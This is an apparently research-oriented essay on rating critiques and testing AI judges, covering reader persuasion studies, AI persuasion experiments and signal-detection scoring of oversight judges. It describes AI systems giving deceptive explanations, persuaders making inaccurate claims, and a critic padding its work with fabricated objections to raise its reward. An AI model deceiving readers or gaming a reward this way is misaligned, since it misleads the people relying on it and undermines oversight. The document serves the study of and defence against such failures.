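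The taxonomy is suited to giving writers feedback, since they may want to know whether their reasoning or their presentation was at fault, and to studying how the two are related. For critiques, it needs a stricter instruction telling raters to verify a premise before accepting it. Agreement between raters is also too low to put much trust in a single person's score.

When a critique attacks a text, a program or a proof, the claim-by-claim check should come first, because it is the only one of these schemes that requires the rater to produce evidence a third person can inspect. But Liu and colleagues told their checker to ignore whether a criticism was important, so a correct but trivial objection, such as one about a missing minor citation, can pass. The objections that pass therefore still need a score for centrality, which is more useful than their number to a judge deciding whether to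 accept the work.

For philosophy, long-range strategy and other subjects with nothing to check against, the LMCA rubric is the best of these options if enough expert time is available. At ten minutes each, 1,000 critiques take one expert about 170 hours, not counting second opinions. It makes sense to reserve those for vague critiques and ones in the middle of the scale, where a single rater is least reliable. When rewarding a critic, the product of strength and centrality is safer than the overall score, but correctness has to count as well, or the critic could add nine fabricated objections to one sound one without penalty.

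## How far persuasion follows sound reasoning in human readers

Asking readers whether an objection convinces them takes little time, while an expert needs about ten minutes to rate its substance. If sound objections usually convinced readers and unsound ones usually didn't, asking readers could replace the expert rating. How well readers make this distinction depends on what they are reading and, above all, on whether they can check it.

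### Experts' scores and readers' preferences

Collections of rated arguments suggest that sound reasoning and persuasiveness tend to go together. When three experts scored 304 web-debate posts for the Dagstuhl corpus, their scores for cogency (logical quality) and effectiveness (persuasive power) correlated at 0.81, where 1 would mean that either score predicts the other perfectly. Their scores for overall quality correlated at 0.84 with cogency and 0.81 with effectiveness.

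However, nobody in this exercise measured persuasion. Each expert estimated how well a post would persuade its audience and also judged its logic, so the 0.81 is a correlation between two judgments by the same person. The correlation with effectiveness was only 0.60 for acceptable premises, the part of cogency that matters most here because the fabricated objection to `largest` fails on a false premise. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two scores have in common, so effectiveness shares 66% of its variation with cogency but 36% with acceptable premises.

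Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) ran a better test in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, because they took the preferences and the expert scores from different people. Crowd workers had picked the more convincing argument in each of 736 pairs from the same debates, and experts had scored every argument separately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the experts always score the preferred argument higher and −1 if they always score it lower. Tau was 0.64 for overall quality and 0.59 for cogency. Without ties, 0.59 would mean that the experts found the preferred argument more cogent in about 80% of pairs.

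Readers' preferences matched the experts' view of the logic much better than chance (tau = 0.59), but they matched the experts' view of the rhetoric equally well (tau for effectiveness = 0.59). We therefore can't tell from these preferences whether readers were responding to the logic or the rhetoric.

One pair of arguments was about whether advancing the common good is better than personal pursuit. The argument readers preferred was that the founding fathers, Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King made huge advances for the common good and are honoured for it. The other was that it's better to give than to receive. Readers called the first argument more credible and better thought through, and it does offer examples rather than a saying. But Edison made a lot of money from his inventions, so he is an odd example of someone who put the common good first, and a reader can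 prefer the argument without ever thinking about that.

The reasons crowd workers chose are equally hard to interpret. The most common, chosen for 536 of the 736 pairs, was that the preferred argument had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. This label combines the amount of support with its quality. In 115 pairs, they said the losing argument had no credible evidence or no facts. For these pairs, tau for the experts' scores on acceptable premises was only 0.49, which Wachsmuth and colleagues had not expected.

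The mix of posts probably inflates all these figures. Some posts are abusive, off topic or incomprehensible, and these score badly on every dimension, which raises the correlations. Critiques by a current language model rarely have these faults. Among critiques that are all fluent and relevant, convincingness could be a much poorer guide to soundness.

### One impression, several scores

Two ratings from the same person may correlate partly because of a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score. A reader who finds the objection about lost values clear and technical, and doesn't trace the loop, may give it 4 out of 5 for effectiveness and then 4 for cogency, since nothing in the text looks wrong. The same reader may give a clumsily worded version of the true objection 2 for both. The effectiveness and cogency scores then match perfectly, even though the reader has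 checked neither objection.

If every score is the sum of a general impression and independent noise, and the impression accounts for 85% of the variation, then any two dimensions will correlate at 0.85, even if no rater has thought about them separately.

*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) reports a pattern that fits this explanation, although it doesn't use the term. Linguists and crowd workers rated the texts in GAQCorpus. On debate posts, the crowd's scores for the different dimensions correlated at between 0.83 and 0.96, so its rating of how well a post would persuade closely predicted its rating of the post's logic, or cogency. The linguists' scores correlated less across dimensions, and Ng and colleagues concluded that the linguists were more discerning. The two groups barely agreed about the posts' cogency.

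Averaging explains some of the difference between the groups. Each crowd score is the mean of ten ratings, while each linguist score is the mean of at most three, and averaging more ratings removes more of the noise that weakens a correlation.

The crowd in the 2017 comparison also seemed better at judging manner than substance. Its average scores agreed with the experts' at 0.54 for appropriate language and 0.53 for arrangement, but at only 0.27 for cogency. On whether an argument adequately rebutted objections to it, agreement was worse than chance, at −0.17. But this depends on how one combines the ratings. When Wachsmuth and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to reliable raters, agreement rose to 0.38 for cogency and fell to 0.26 for appropriate language. (For effectiveness and reasonableness, they give average-based figures of 0.13 and 0.33 over all 304 arguments, whereas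 Lauscher and colleagues quote 0.38 and 0.13 for the same crowd.)

Length may be what creates the impression. In GAQCorpus, the number of characters in a text correlated with its quality scores at between 0.34 and 0.44, with the highest correlation for the cogency of debate posts. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple statistical models to predict the Dagstuhl scores from features of the text. On the scale from 1 to 3, guessing the average cogency score every time gave a typical error of 0.44. A model that used only counts and ratios of things like words and sentences reduced this to 0.37, the same as a model that used all their features.

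Such counts cannot show whether a premise is true. A longer argument has more room for support, so some of this is legitimate, but Wachsmuth and Werner say it casts doubt on the validity of the scores. On five of the 15 dimensions, their full model also came closer to the experts' majority score than one of the three experts did, although that expert's own votes helped form the majority.

The correlations may not be due entirely to a halo effect. Cogency may itself help an argument persuade, and people who reason carefully may also tend to write well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary an argument's quality and see whether readers respond.

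### When better arguments persuade

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002), who studies persuasion, asks whether arguing properly makes people convince fewer readers. He draws on his own meta-analyses, which pool many experiments of this kind, each comparing two versions of a message. A positive correlation in the table means that the practice being tested made messages more persuasive.

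| Practice | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the overall conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| Stating the conclusion in more detail | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refuting opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

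Good practice in argument helps persuade readers, which counts against the cynical view that honest arguers are at a disadvantage. But the effects are small and unreliable. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found a median correlation of about 0.10 across many such choices. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, a correlation of that size means that about 55% are persuaded after reading the better version and 45% after reading the worse one. The range they would expect for a new study's result included negative values, so the version that does better on average may well do worse in the next study.

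A more basic problem is that a false objection can follow all of these practices. A critic who says that `largest` loses large values can state this plainly, explain the supposed mechanism in full, cite the Python documentation and "refute" the reply that `best` never decreases. O'Keefe's results concern how people argue, so they don't show whether readers can tell that a well-presented premise is false. His *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) discusses findings that suggest persuasive success and good conduct may sometimes conflict.

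In another line of research that O'Keefe describes, researchers write messages with strong arguments (good evidence, important consequences) or weak ones (poor evidence, trivial consequences), then vary how much thought readers give them, often by changing how much the topic affects the reader. Strong arguments generally persuade better, and their advantage grows when people think harder. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman asked students to consider a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who would have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while students who would have left before it took effect responded mainly to the proposer's expertise.

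The finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers is weaker evidence that these readers favour sound arguments than it seems. Researchers in this tradition have usually selected their strong arguments by testing which ones prompt favourable thoughts in similar readers, so "strong" partly means "persuasive to people who think about it". The research does show that inattentive readers rely on other cues, such as who is speaking.

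Puzzles with a right answer avoid the circularity. In 2014, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against the answers they had chosen to such puzzles. Many switched to the correct answer after reading an argument for it, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. We could hardly expect persuasion to track truth more closely. It probably does so here because readers can check the argument for the correct answer themselves, much as anyone can follow the loop in `largest` with −3 and −1.

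### Explanations that convince and are wrong

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included neuroscience that had no bearing on the logic. All groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to people with no training and to students on a neuroscience course. It did not have this effect on neuroscience experts.

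Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations that argue for the wrong answer. They had 1,192 Americans rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. Half the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and half also saw a reason. About half the verdicts each participant saw were deceptive. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected the better ones.

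According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that this was true because the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The detail about Raleigh makes the explanation sound researched.

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, which gives readers no argument to assess. When a critic's verdict is assigned, the verdict carries no information, so the explanation's added effect matters more.

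Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest novelty and emotion may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move after a deceptive explanation, since someone who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. This comparison was not preregistered, and it is weak evidence that falsehood is inherently more persuasive.

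The trivia items also need some caution, because at least one is mislabelled. In a printed example, "The black box in a plane is black" is listed as true, and the "deceptive" explanation is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can see it after a crash. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so a participant who believed this explanation was right. The results above come from the headlines and don't depend on this item.

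An explanation was logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. Saying that Newsmax has supported Donald Trump, for example, is an invalid explanation because it wouldn't show that the network plans to expand. The most useful result for judging critiques is that readers were less inclined to believe false headlines after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (coefficient −0.35). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the negative sign and the paper's conclusion both indicate a decrease. For true headlines, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

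So readers noticed, at least some of the time, when a reason didn't support the conclusion, but they couldn't tell when a well-chosen reason was false. The objection about lost values relies on a false reason that would support its conclusion if it were true, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will accept it.

Traits that might have protected people didn't do so reliably. Participants who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly less affected. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. They rated their own knowledge, though, so this result may reflect confidence rather than expertise.

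In 2023, Si and colleagues had crowd workers check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who read the explanations were faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Average accuracy can hide this over-reliance when most explanations are correct, and a critic with an assigned verdict may be wrong far more often than an ordinary assistant.

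### Seventy-seven thousand conversations about politics

The largest experiments on AI persuasion let researchers vary the persuader instead of the message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a team from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and other universities had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. The model tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

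An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

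Hackenburg and colleagues then had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of these claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but this share usually fell when persuasion rose. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Change to the persuader | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
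|---|---|---|
| Newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to supply facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

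The number of claims a model makes seems to explain its persuasiveness better than their falsehood does. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. But telling a model to make things up did not significantly change how persuasive it was, as the last row of the table shows. That test was weak, since the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims.

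The most persuasive combination the researchers could identify produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 on average. Participants received over three times as many true claims and about seven times as many false ones, and they moved further towards the model's position. In a conversation of average length, nine minutes, they would have about 24 seconds to read, check and reply to each of 22 claims.

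We can infer little from these figures about how often a judge would accept a fabricated fault, and a ten-point change of opinion can't be read as a 10% error rate. A participant who comes to favour a tax or a housing policy more hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the position may be reasonable and the conversation may have given good reasons for it. The claim that `largest` loses large values, however, is either true or false, and the judge can check it against the code. The participants also had nothing at stake and no duty to verify anything, whereas a judge's task is to decide whether the objection is correct.

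The effect of volume is more likely to carry over from political conversations to critiques. A critique that lists twenty specific faults may seem thorough for the same reason that a conversation with twenty facts seems well informed, and the judge is unlikely to check all twenty. This can lead to a badly supported opinion in politics. When the judge is overseeing work, one serious fault is enough to reject it, so a single fabricated objection that nobody checked can cause sound work to be rejected.

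### When a reader's conviction is good evidence

How well a reader's conviction indicates that an objection is sound depends largely on how often the reader checks. In an invented example, a reader who judges by impression accepts 60% of sound objections and 50% of unsound ones, while a reader who checks every objection accepts 95% and 5%. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2 for the first reader and 19 for the second. A reader who checks half of the objections accepts 77.5% of the sound ones and 27.5% of the unsound ones, a ratio of only 2.8. Checking 80% raises the ratio to 6.3, but the reader still accepts 14% of unsound objections, and 10 of those 14 percentage points come from objections that went unchecked.

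Motivation and time determine how often a reader checks arguments. The students who would have to take the exam paid attention to the arguments, and a judge who answers for the decision has a similar reason to do so. But even a motivated judge has limited time, and a critic can use it up by adding objections. A judge's verdict on one precise objection is therefore better evidence than their general impression of a long list, even if the list contains that objection.

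Readers who know the subject use their time better. The experts in the neuroscience experiment recognized that the extra material was irrelevant, but the students did not, so a little training may not be enough. Asking readers how much they know is also unreliable, because participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable were, if anything, easier to mislead about false headlines. A short test on material with known answers would be a better way to choose judges.

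The ability to check a claim matters most, because the other conditions achieve little without it. An attentive expert with plenty of time can see that a bus tour would support the headline about Planned Parenthood, but still has to find out whether there is one. A beginner with two minutes, the code for `largest` and a list of negative numbers is in a better position, because they can test the code on the list.

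## Building a test set and scoring the judge

A judge who checks each objection will often make the same decision as one who goes by how well it is written, since many sound objections are also well written. To tell these judges apart, a tester needs critiques already known to be sound or unsound, each in versions that differ only in style. The tester also needs a score that separates skill at spotting unsound objections from a general reluctance to accept any.

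### Work with known faults

The first step is to collect work with known faults, found through tests, proof checking or expert review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight experiments record only whether an answer is right, so nobody can tell whether a judge who rejects a wrong answer has found the actual fault. Their five datasets also record experts' findings about the reasoning.

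| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | What the annotations record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 maths, science and finance questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 inserted an error, which the researchers checked and revised | The first wrong step |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 wrote drafts, and specialists made most of them subtler | The first wrong step |
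| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers | The model's own mistakes | Two doctors' assessments of each answer |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, half with a correct program and half with a faulty one | GPT-4 inserted a bug that it later failed to notice | Programmers' comments on one argument for each program and one against |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for assigned answers | A verdict on every sentence |

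Even expert labels need care. The doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet neither doctor chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions, and Recchia and colleagues marked those as unreliable. In CELS, a sentence counts as flawed only if at least two experts object to it. If only one objects, the sentence counts as ambiguous and isn't scored, which removes about a fifth of the sentences on surgery. Excluding these sentences makes the labels more trustworthy but probably makes the test easier, since judges are likely to struggle with sentences that divided the experts.

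Running a program against tests avoids disagreements between experts, but the tests may check for behavior that the task didn't specify. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI models audit short Python functions and counted a function as defective if it failed tests hidden from the auditors. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective functions. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters agreed that the written specification didn't determine what the function should return. For example, a function called `largest` might fail a test for its answer on an empty list when nobody had specified that answer.

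Supposedly correct work can also contain errors. Dong built 74 reports of scientific results that were meant to be error-free, and an auditor flagged 12 of them. Eight of those flags were justified, including one for a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. A tester should therefore read an objection to supposedly correct work before counting the judge's acceptance of it as a mistake.

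The judge also needs a clear description of what the work was supposed to do. In another of Dong's experiments, each program carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they solved only one step. When the description named the step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the same programs.

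### Critiques for both verdicts

Next, a critic argues once that each item is wrong and once that it is right. For the faulty and repaired versions of `largest`, this gives four texts, an objection to each version and a defence of each. The defences help to identify a judge that agrees with whatever it reads, because such a judge will accept both the objection to a function and the defence of it. CELS already has this structure, since each of its two models argued for both answers to 113 two-option questions.

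A judge could still succeed on these four texts by solving the problems itself. The test set therefore also needs baseless objections to faulty work, such as the claim that the original `largest` loses large values. The judge then sees a true and a false objection to the same function, and can't tell them apart just by knowing that the function is wrong. A tester can produce the false objection by showing a critic the real fault and asking for a different one, but somebody must confirm that it is false, since the function may have a second bug.

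The critic should get the same instructions for correct and faulty work, but in Python650 it did not. Recchia and colleagues had picked faulty programs whose bug GPT-4 missed, so GPT-4's arguments in favour of those programs all came from an ordinary request to look for bugs. Its arguments against them all came from prompts that asked it to point out a bug or to write as a potentially manipulative programmer would. If the different prompts led to different wording, that could help a judge guess which arguments were right.

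The judge should also know that the critic's verdicts were assigned, or the test will partly measure what the judge believes about critics.

### A label for every critique

The test set's design determines whether an assigned verdict is right, but the reasons given for it still need checking. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 Python650 arguments for the right verdict, according to an AI model's reading of the programmers' comments.

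In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a smaller scale when graduate students assessed critiques of maths solutions. The critic, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave the right verdict 81.3% of the time, but nearly a third of those right verdicts (26.0% of all critiques) came with a poor analysis. Some of these critiques missed the real error in a wrong solution, and others approved a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong.

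The students also rated 14.6% of the critiques as high quality despite a wrong verdict, but this figure results from an odd labelling rule. When the verdict was wrong, Tang and colleagues asked only whether the analysis contradicted it. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution therefore counted as high quality, because its analysis agreed with its verdict. It is safer to apply the same tests of existence, importance and support to every critique, whatever its verdict.

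Different kinds of objection require different evidence. Marro and colleagues distinguish claims that an answer contains a specific error, claims that the question itself is ambiguous or inconsistent, and claims that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it. A failing input can show that an answer is wrong, but showing that a question is ambiguous takes two incompatible readings of it. One of Dong's 44 functions had an ambiguous specification, so an auditor who objected to the ambiguity would have been right, even though the hidden tests recorded a different fault.

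Each critique needs at least two independent labels, especially if its verdict is right but its reasoning is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the *FindTheFlaws* tests with newer models and checked whether each explanation of an argument's flaws matched an annotator's. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model's explanation matched 77% of the time and another human expert's matched 60% of the time. When the argument reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. Because experts often point to different problems, one annotator's comments are a poor answer key.

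### Plain and polished versions

The tester then rewrites every critique in a plain style and a polished one without changing its content. A plain version of the fabricated objection to `largest` might say, "`best` changes during the loop, so a big number near the start can get lost if smaller ones come later." A polished version could make the same false claim by saying that the function "carries mutable state across iterations, so an early maximum may be superseded by subsequent, smaller elements".

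Polishing a critique can easily change its content by accident. If the polished version calls the problem "a well-known bug in such loops", it has added a claim, and if it drops the line number or the failing input, it has removed something the judge could check. One way to catch such changes is to list the claims, quotations and examples in the original critique and have someone who doesn't know its label compare both versions with the list. Length also needs checking, because a polished version is usually longer, and a judge that prefers it may only be responding to the extra words.

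A human judge should see only one version of each critique, since remembering one would affect the decision about the other. An AI judge can assess both in separate sessions. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an account of training a model to rate philosophical critiques, notes that a judge may rely on superficial cues that survive rewriting. Ratings that change between versions are therefore stronger evidence that a judge is swayed by style than stable ratings are that it checks the argument.

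### Discrimination and leniency

Suppose the test has 50 grounded and 50 baseless objections, each written in both styles, giving 100 grounded and 100 baseless critiques. A judge accepts 80 of the grounded critiques and 45 of the baseless ones. The 80% acceptance rate isn't enough to show that the judge is good, because a judge that accepted 80% of grounded and baseless critiques alike would match it.

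Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two factors that affect these rates, discrimination and the criterion. It assumes that each critique gives the judge an impression of soundness, and that the judge accepts the critique when that impression passes some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions from grounded critiques form one bell curve and those from baseless critiques form another of the same width. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

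*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of grounded critiques that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of baseless ones it accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For this judge, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.45) is −0.13, so *d′* is about 0.97 and *c* is −0.36. A *d′* of 0 would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The negative *c* means that the judge is lenient. With the same *d′* and a *c* of 0, it would accept 69% of the grounded critiques and 31% of the baseless ones. Telling this judge to be stricter would therefore make it reject more baseless critiques but also more grounded ones, and the overall share of correct decisions would barely change, from 67.5% to 69%.

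The results for each style reveal more.

| Critiques | Grounded accepted | Baseless accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| Plain | 78% | 30% | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| Polished | 82% | 60% | 0.66 | −0.58 |

Polish raises the judge's acceptance of grounded critiques by only 4 percentage points, to 82%, but doubles its acceptance of baseless ones, to 60%. The judge becomes more lenient (*c* moves further below zero) and also worse at telling the two kinds apart (*d′* falls by about half). If polish had only made it more lenient, a judge that accepted 60% of the baseless critiques would have accepted 94% of the grounded ones. The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a plain critique is grounded by 2.6 (78 divided by 30), but multiplies the odds for a polished one by only 1.4.

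*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) offers a companion measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, which is the share of a judge's originally correct decisions that become wrong after a superficial feature changes. In the example, the judge correctly rejected 35 of the 50 baseless objections in plain style and 20 in polished style, so at least 15 of the 35 correct decisions (43%) flipped. The measure doesn't count decisions that change from wrong to right. Those are worth counting separately, because a judge that accepts a true objection only when it is polished is also responding to style.

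This test is fairly small. If we treat the critiques as independent, the 30-point rise in accepted baseless critiques has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is clearly not due to chance alone. The fall in *d′* is 0.64, with a margin of about 0.76, so it could still be due to chance. Roughly twice as many critiques would be enough to tell whether it is.

Dong's auditors show what goes wrong when someone reports only one of the two rates. One auditor, reading every function eight times, reported a serious fault in 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. A stronger model from the company whose model had written the code did so in only 3.6% and 3.3%. When minor findings counted as well, the first auditor flagged 34.5% and 19.3%, and the stronger one 59.1% and 34.0%. The formula gives the first auditor a *d′* of 0.47 under both rules, so including minor findings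 only made it readier to flag. The stronger model's *d′* rises from 0.04 to 0.64, apparently because it noticed many faults but seldom called them serious. (Dong ran the two with different settings, so this isn't a clean comparison of their ability.)

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affects only the criterion. In 168,000 trials with three models, changing the temperature also changed discrimination. A tester therefore can't use temperature to make an AI judge stricter without also changing how well it judges, and should keep it fixed.

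The two quantities also help to state predictions about how a persuasive text affects a judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers AI overseers that read a long record of apparently careful work. The record might make errors harder to notice, which would lower *d′*, or it might give the overseer more to doubt, which would shift the criterion, *c*, towards rejection. In that paper, a negative *c* means a tendency to reject, because a "yes" from the overseer reports a problem. The two effects need different remedies, since an overseer that is merely too suspicious may need only a different threshold.

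### Scoring ratings instead of decisions

Some judges rate critiques on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them. For LMCA, the collection of philosophical critiques with expert ratings from 0 to 1, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted pairwise ranking error. It takes every pair of critiques of the same position and asks whether the judge puts them in the same order as the expert does. For one position, the error is

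*E* = (1/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢⱼ (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

where *n* is the number of pairs, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the expert's overall ratings of the better and the worse critique in each pair. The multiplier *m*ᵢⱼ is 0 if the judge also rates the better one higher, 1 if it rates it lower, and ½ if it rates them equally. The final score is the average of *E* over all positions. Weighting by the gap in the expert's ratings means that swapping critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 costs almost nothing, which is sensible because the expert could easily have put them the other way round.

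Suppose an expert rates critiques A, B and C at 1.00, 0.35 and 0.05, and the judge rates them at 0.80, 0.30 and 0.90.

| Pair | Gap in expert ratings | Judge's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | Right | 0 |
| A and C | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.95 |
| B and C | 0.30 | Wrong | 0.30 |

The error is (0 + 0.95 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.42. Two of the judge's three ratings are close to the expert's, and the error comes entirely from the 0.90 it gave C, an almost worthless critique. A judge that gave all three critiques the same rating would have had a lower error, 0.32. An error of 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of the comparisons were wrong, and the worst possible score depends on how much the critiques differ in quality. In LMCA, where many critiques of the same position are similar in quality, random ratings produced an error of only 0.173.

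Squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's ratings and the expert's, is a more familiar measure, but it rewards judges for hedging. Cooper and colleagues imagine an expert who rates every critique either 0 or 1 and a judge that is right 80% of the time. If the judge also answers 0 or 1, it is off by a full point in 20% of cases, and its squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 instead of 0 and 0.83 instead of 1, it is off by 0.17 in 80% of cases and by 0.83 in the rest, and its squared error falls to 0.16. The hedged ratings contain no new information about any critique, but they make the large mistakes smaller, and squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. A judge that is right only 55% of the time would have a squared error of 0.45 with ratings of 0 or 1, but could reduce it to 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time.

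Hedging is reasonable if the ratings are meant to express the judge's uncertainty, but it makes judges harder to compare, because a poor judge that hedges can score better than a good one that doesn't. When Cooper and colleagues published LMCA in 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a constant rating equal to the dataset's average (a little over 0.3). Hedging doesn't affect the ranking error, because moving every rating towards the middle leaves the order unchanged.

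For the same reason, the ranking error can't detect leniency. A judge that rated A, B and C at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would have no ranking error, but anyone who accepted every critique it rated above 0.5 would accept C. The measure also needs more than one critique of the same position, and only 279 of the 442 positions in the 2025 version had that many. The public leaderboard that Epoch AI republishes uses the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts' across all critiques. Uniform hedging doesn't affect correlation either, but a judge can score higher by predicting which positions tend to attract weak critiques. Decisions to accept or reject a critique depend on the threshold, so a tester who cares about them should also report *H* and *F*.

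### Shortcuts and misleading samples

A judge can do well on a test set without assessing any arguments if another feature of the critiques predicts their quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that in LMCA, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising the author. The experts didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often tell when it was a model, which may have influenced their ratings somewhat.

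The best way to keep length and style from giving away which objections are grounded is to have the same critic write both grounded and baseless ones at similar lengths. A tester can then check for remaining clues by showing the judge the critiques without the work. Nobody can tell whether smaller values overwrite larger ones in `largest` without seeing the code, so a judge that still separates the true objections from the false ones must be using something other than the code. Some critiques contradict themselves or state a well-known falsehood, so the judge may score a little above chance without the work even in a well-made test.

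Planted faults may be easier to find than the mistakes models make on their own. A model asked to corrupt a correct solution tends to introduce a single wrong step into otherwise tidy work, and a critique of that step is easy to confirm. Recchia and colleagues tried to prevent this in GPQA Diamond Plus by asking specialists for errors that could fool a non-expert with internet access, but they acknowledge that these errors may still differ from those of a model trained to deceive. Dong cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers detected planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. Natural mistakes that ordinary tests didn't catch, like those in Dong's functions, make a harder and more realistic test.

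How a tester selects critiques can also distort the results. Cooper and colleagues had AI judges rate many model-written critiques, then added to the test set ones on which the best judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This finds difficult cases efficiently but makes error rates hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good judges each overrate a random 10% of bad critiques, independently of each other. If the tester keeps only the bad critiques that the first judge overrated, the first judge will fail on all of them and the second on 10%.

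In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the nearly worthless critiques written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people. The judge may be biased toward the way models write. But earlier judges had filtered the model-written critiques and not the human-written ones, so the model-written critiques may include more that any AI judge would overrate. Adding a random, unfiltered sample of critiques to the test set would help separate these explanations and give a usable estimate of how often the judge errs.

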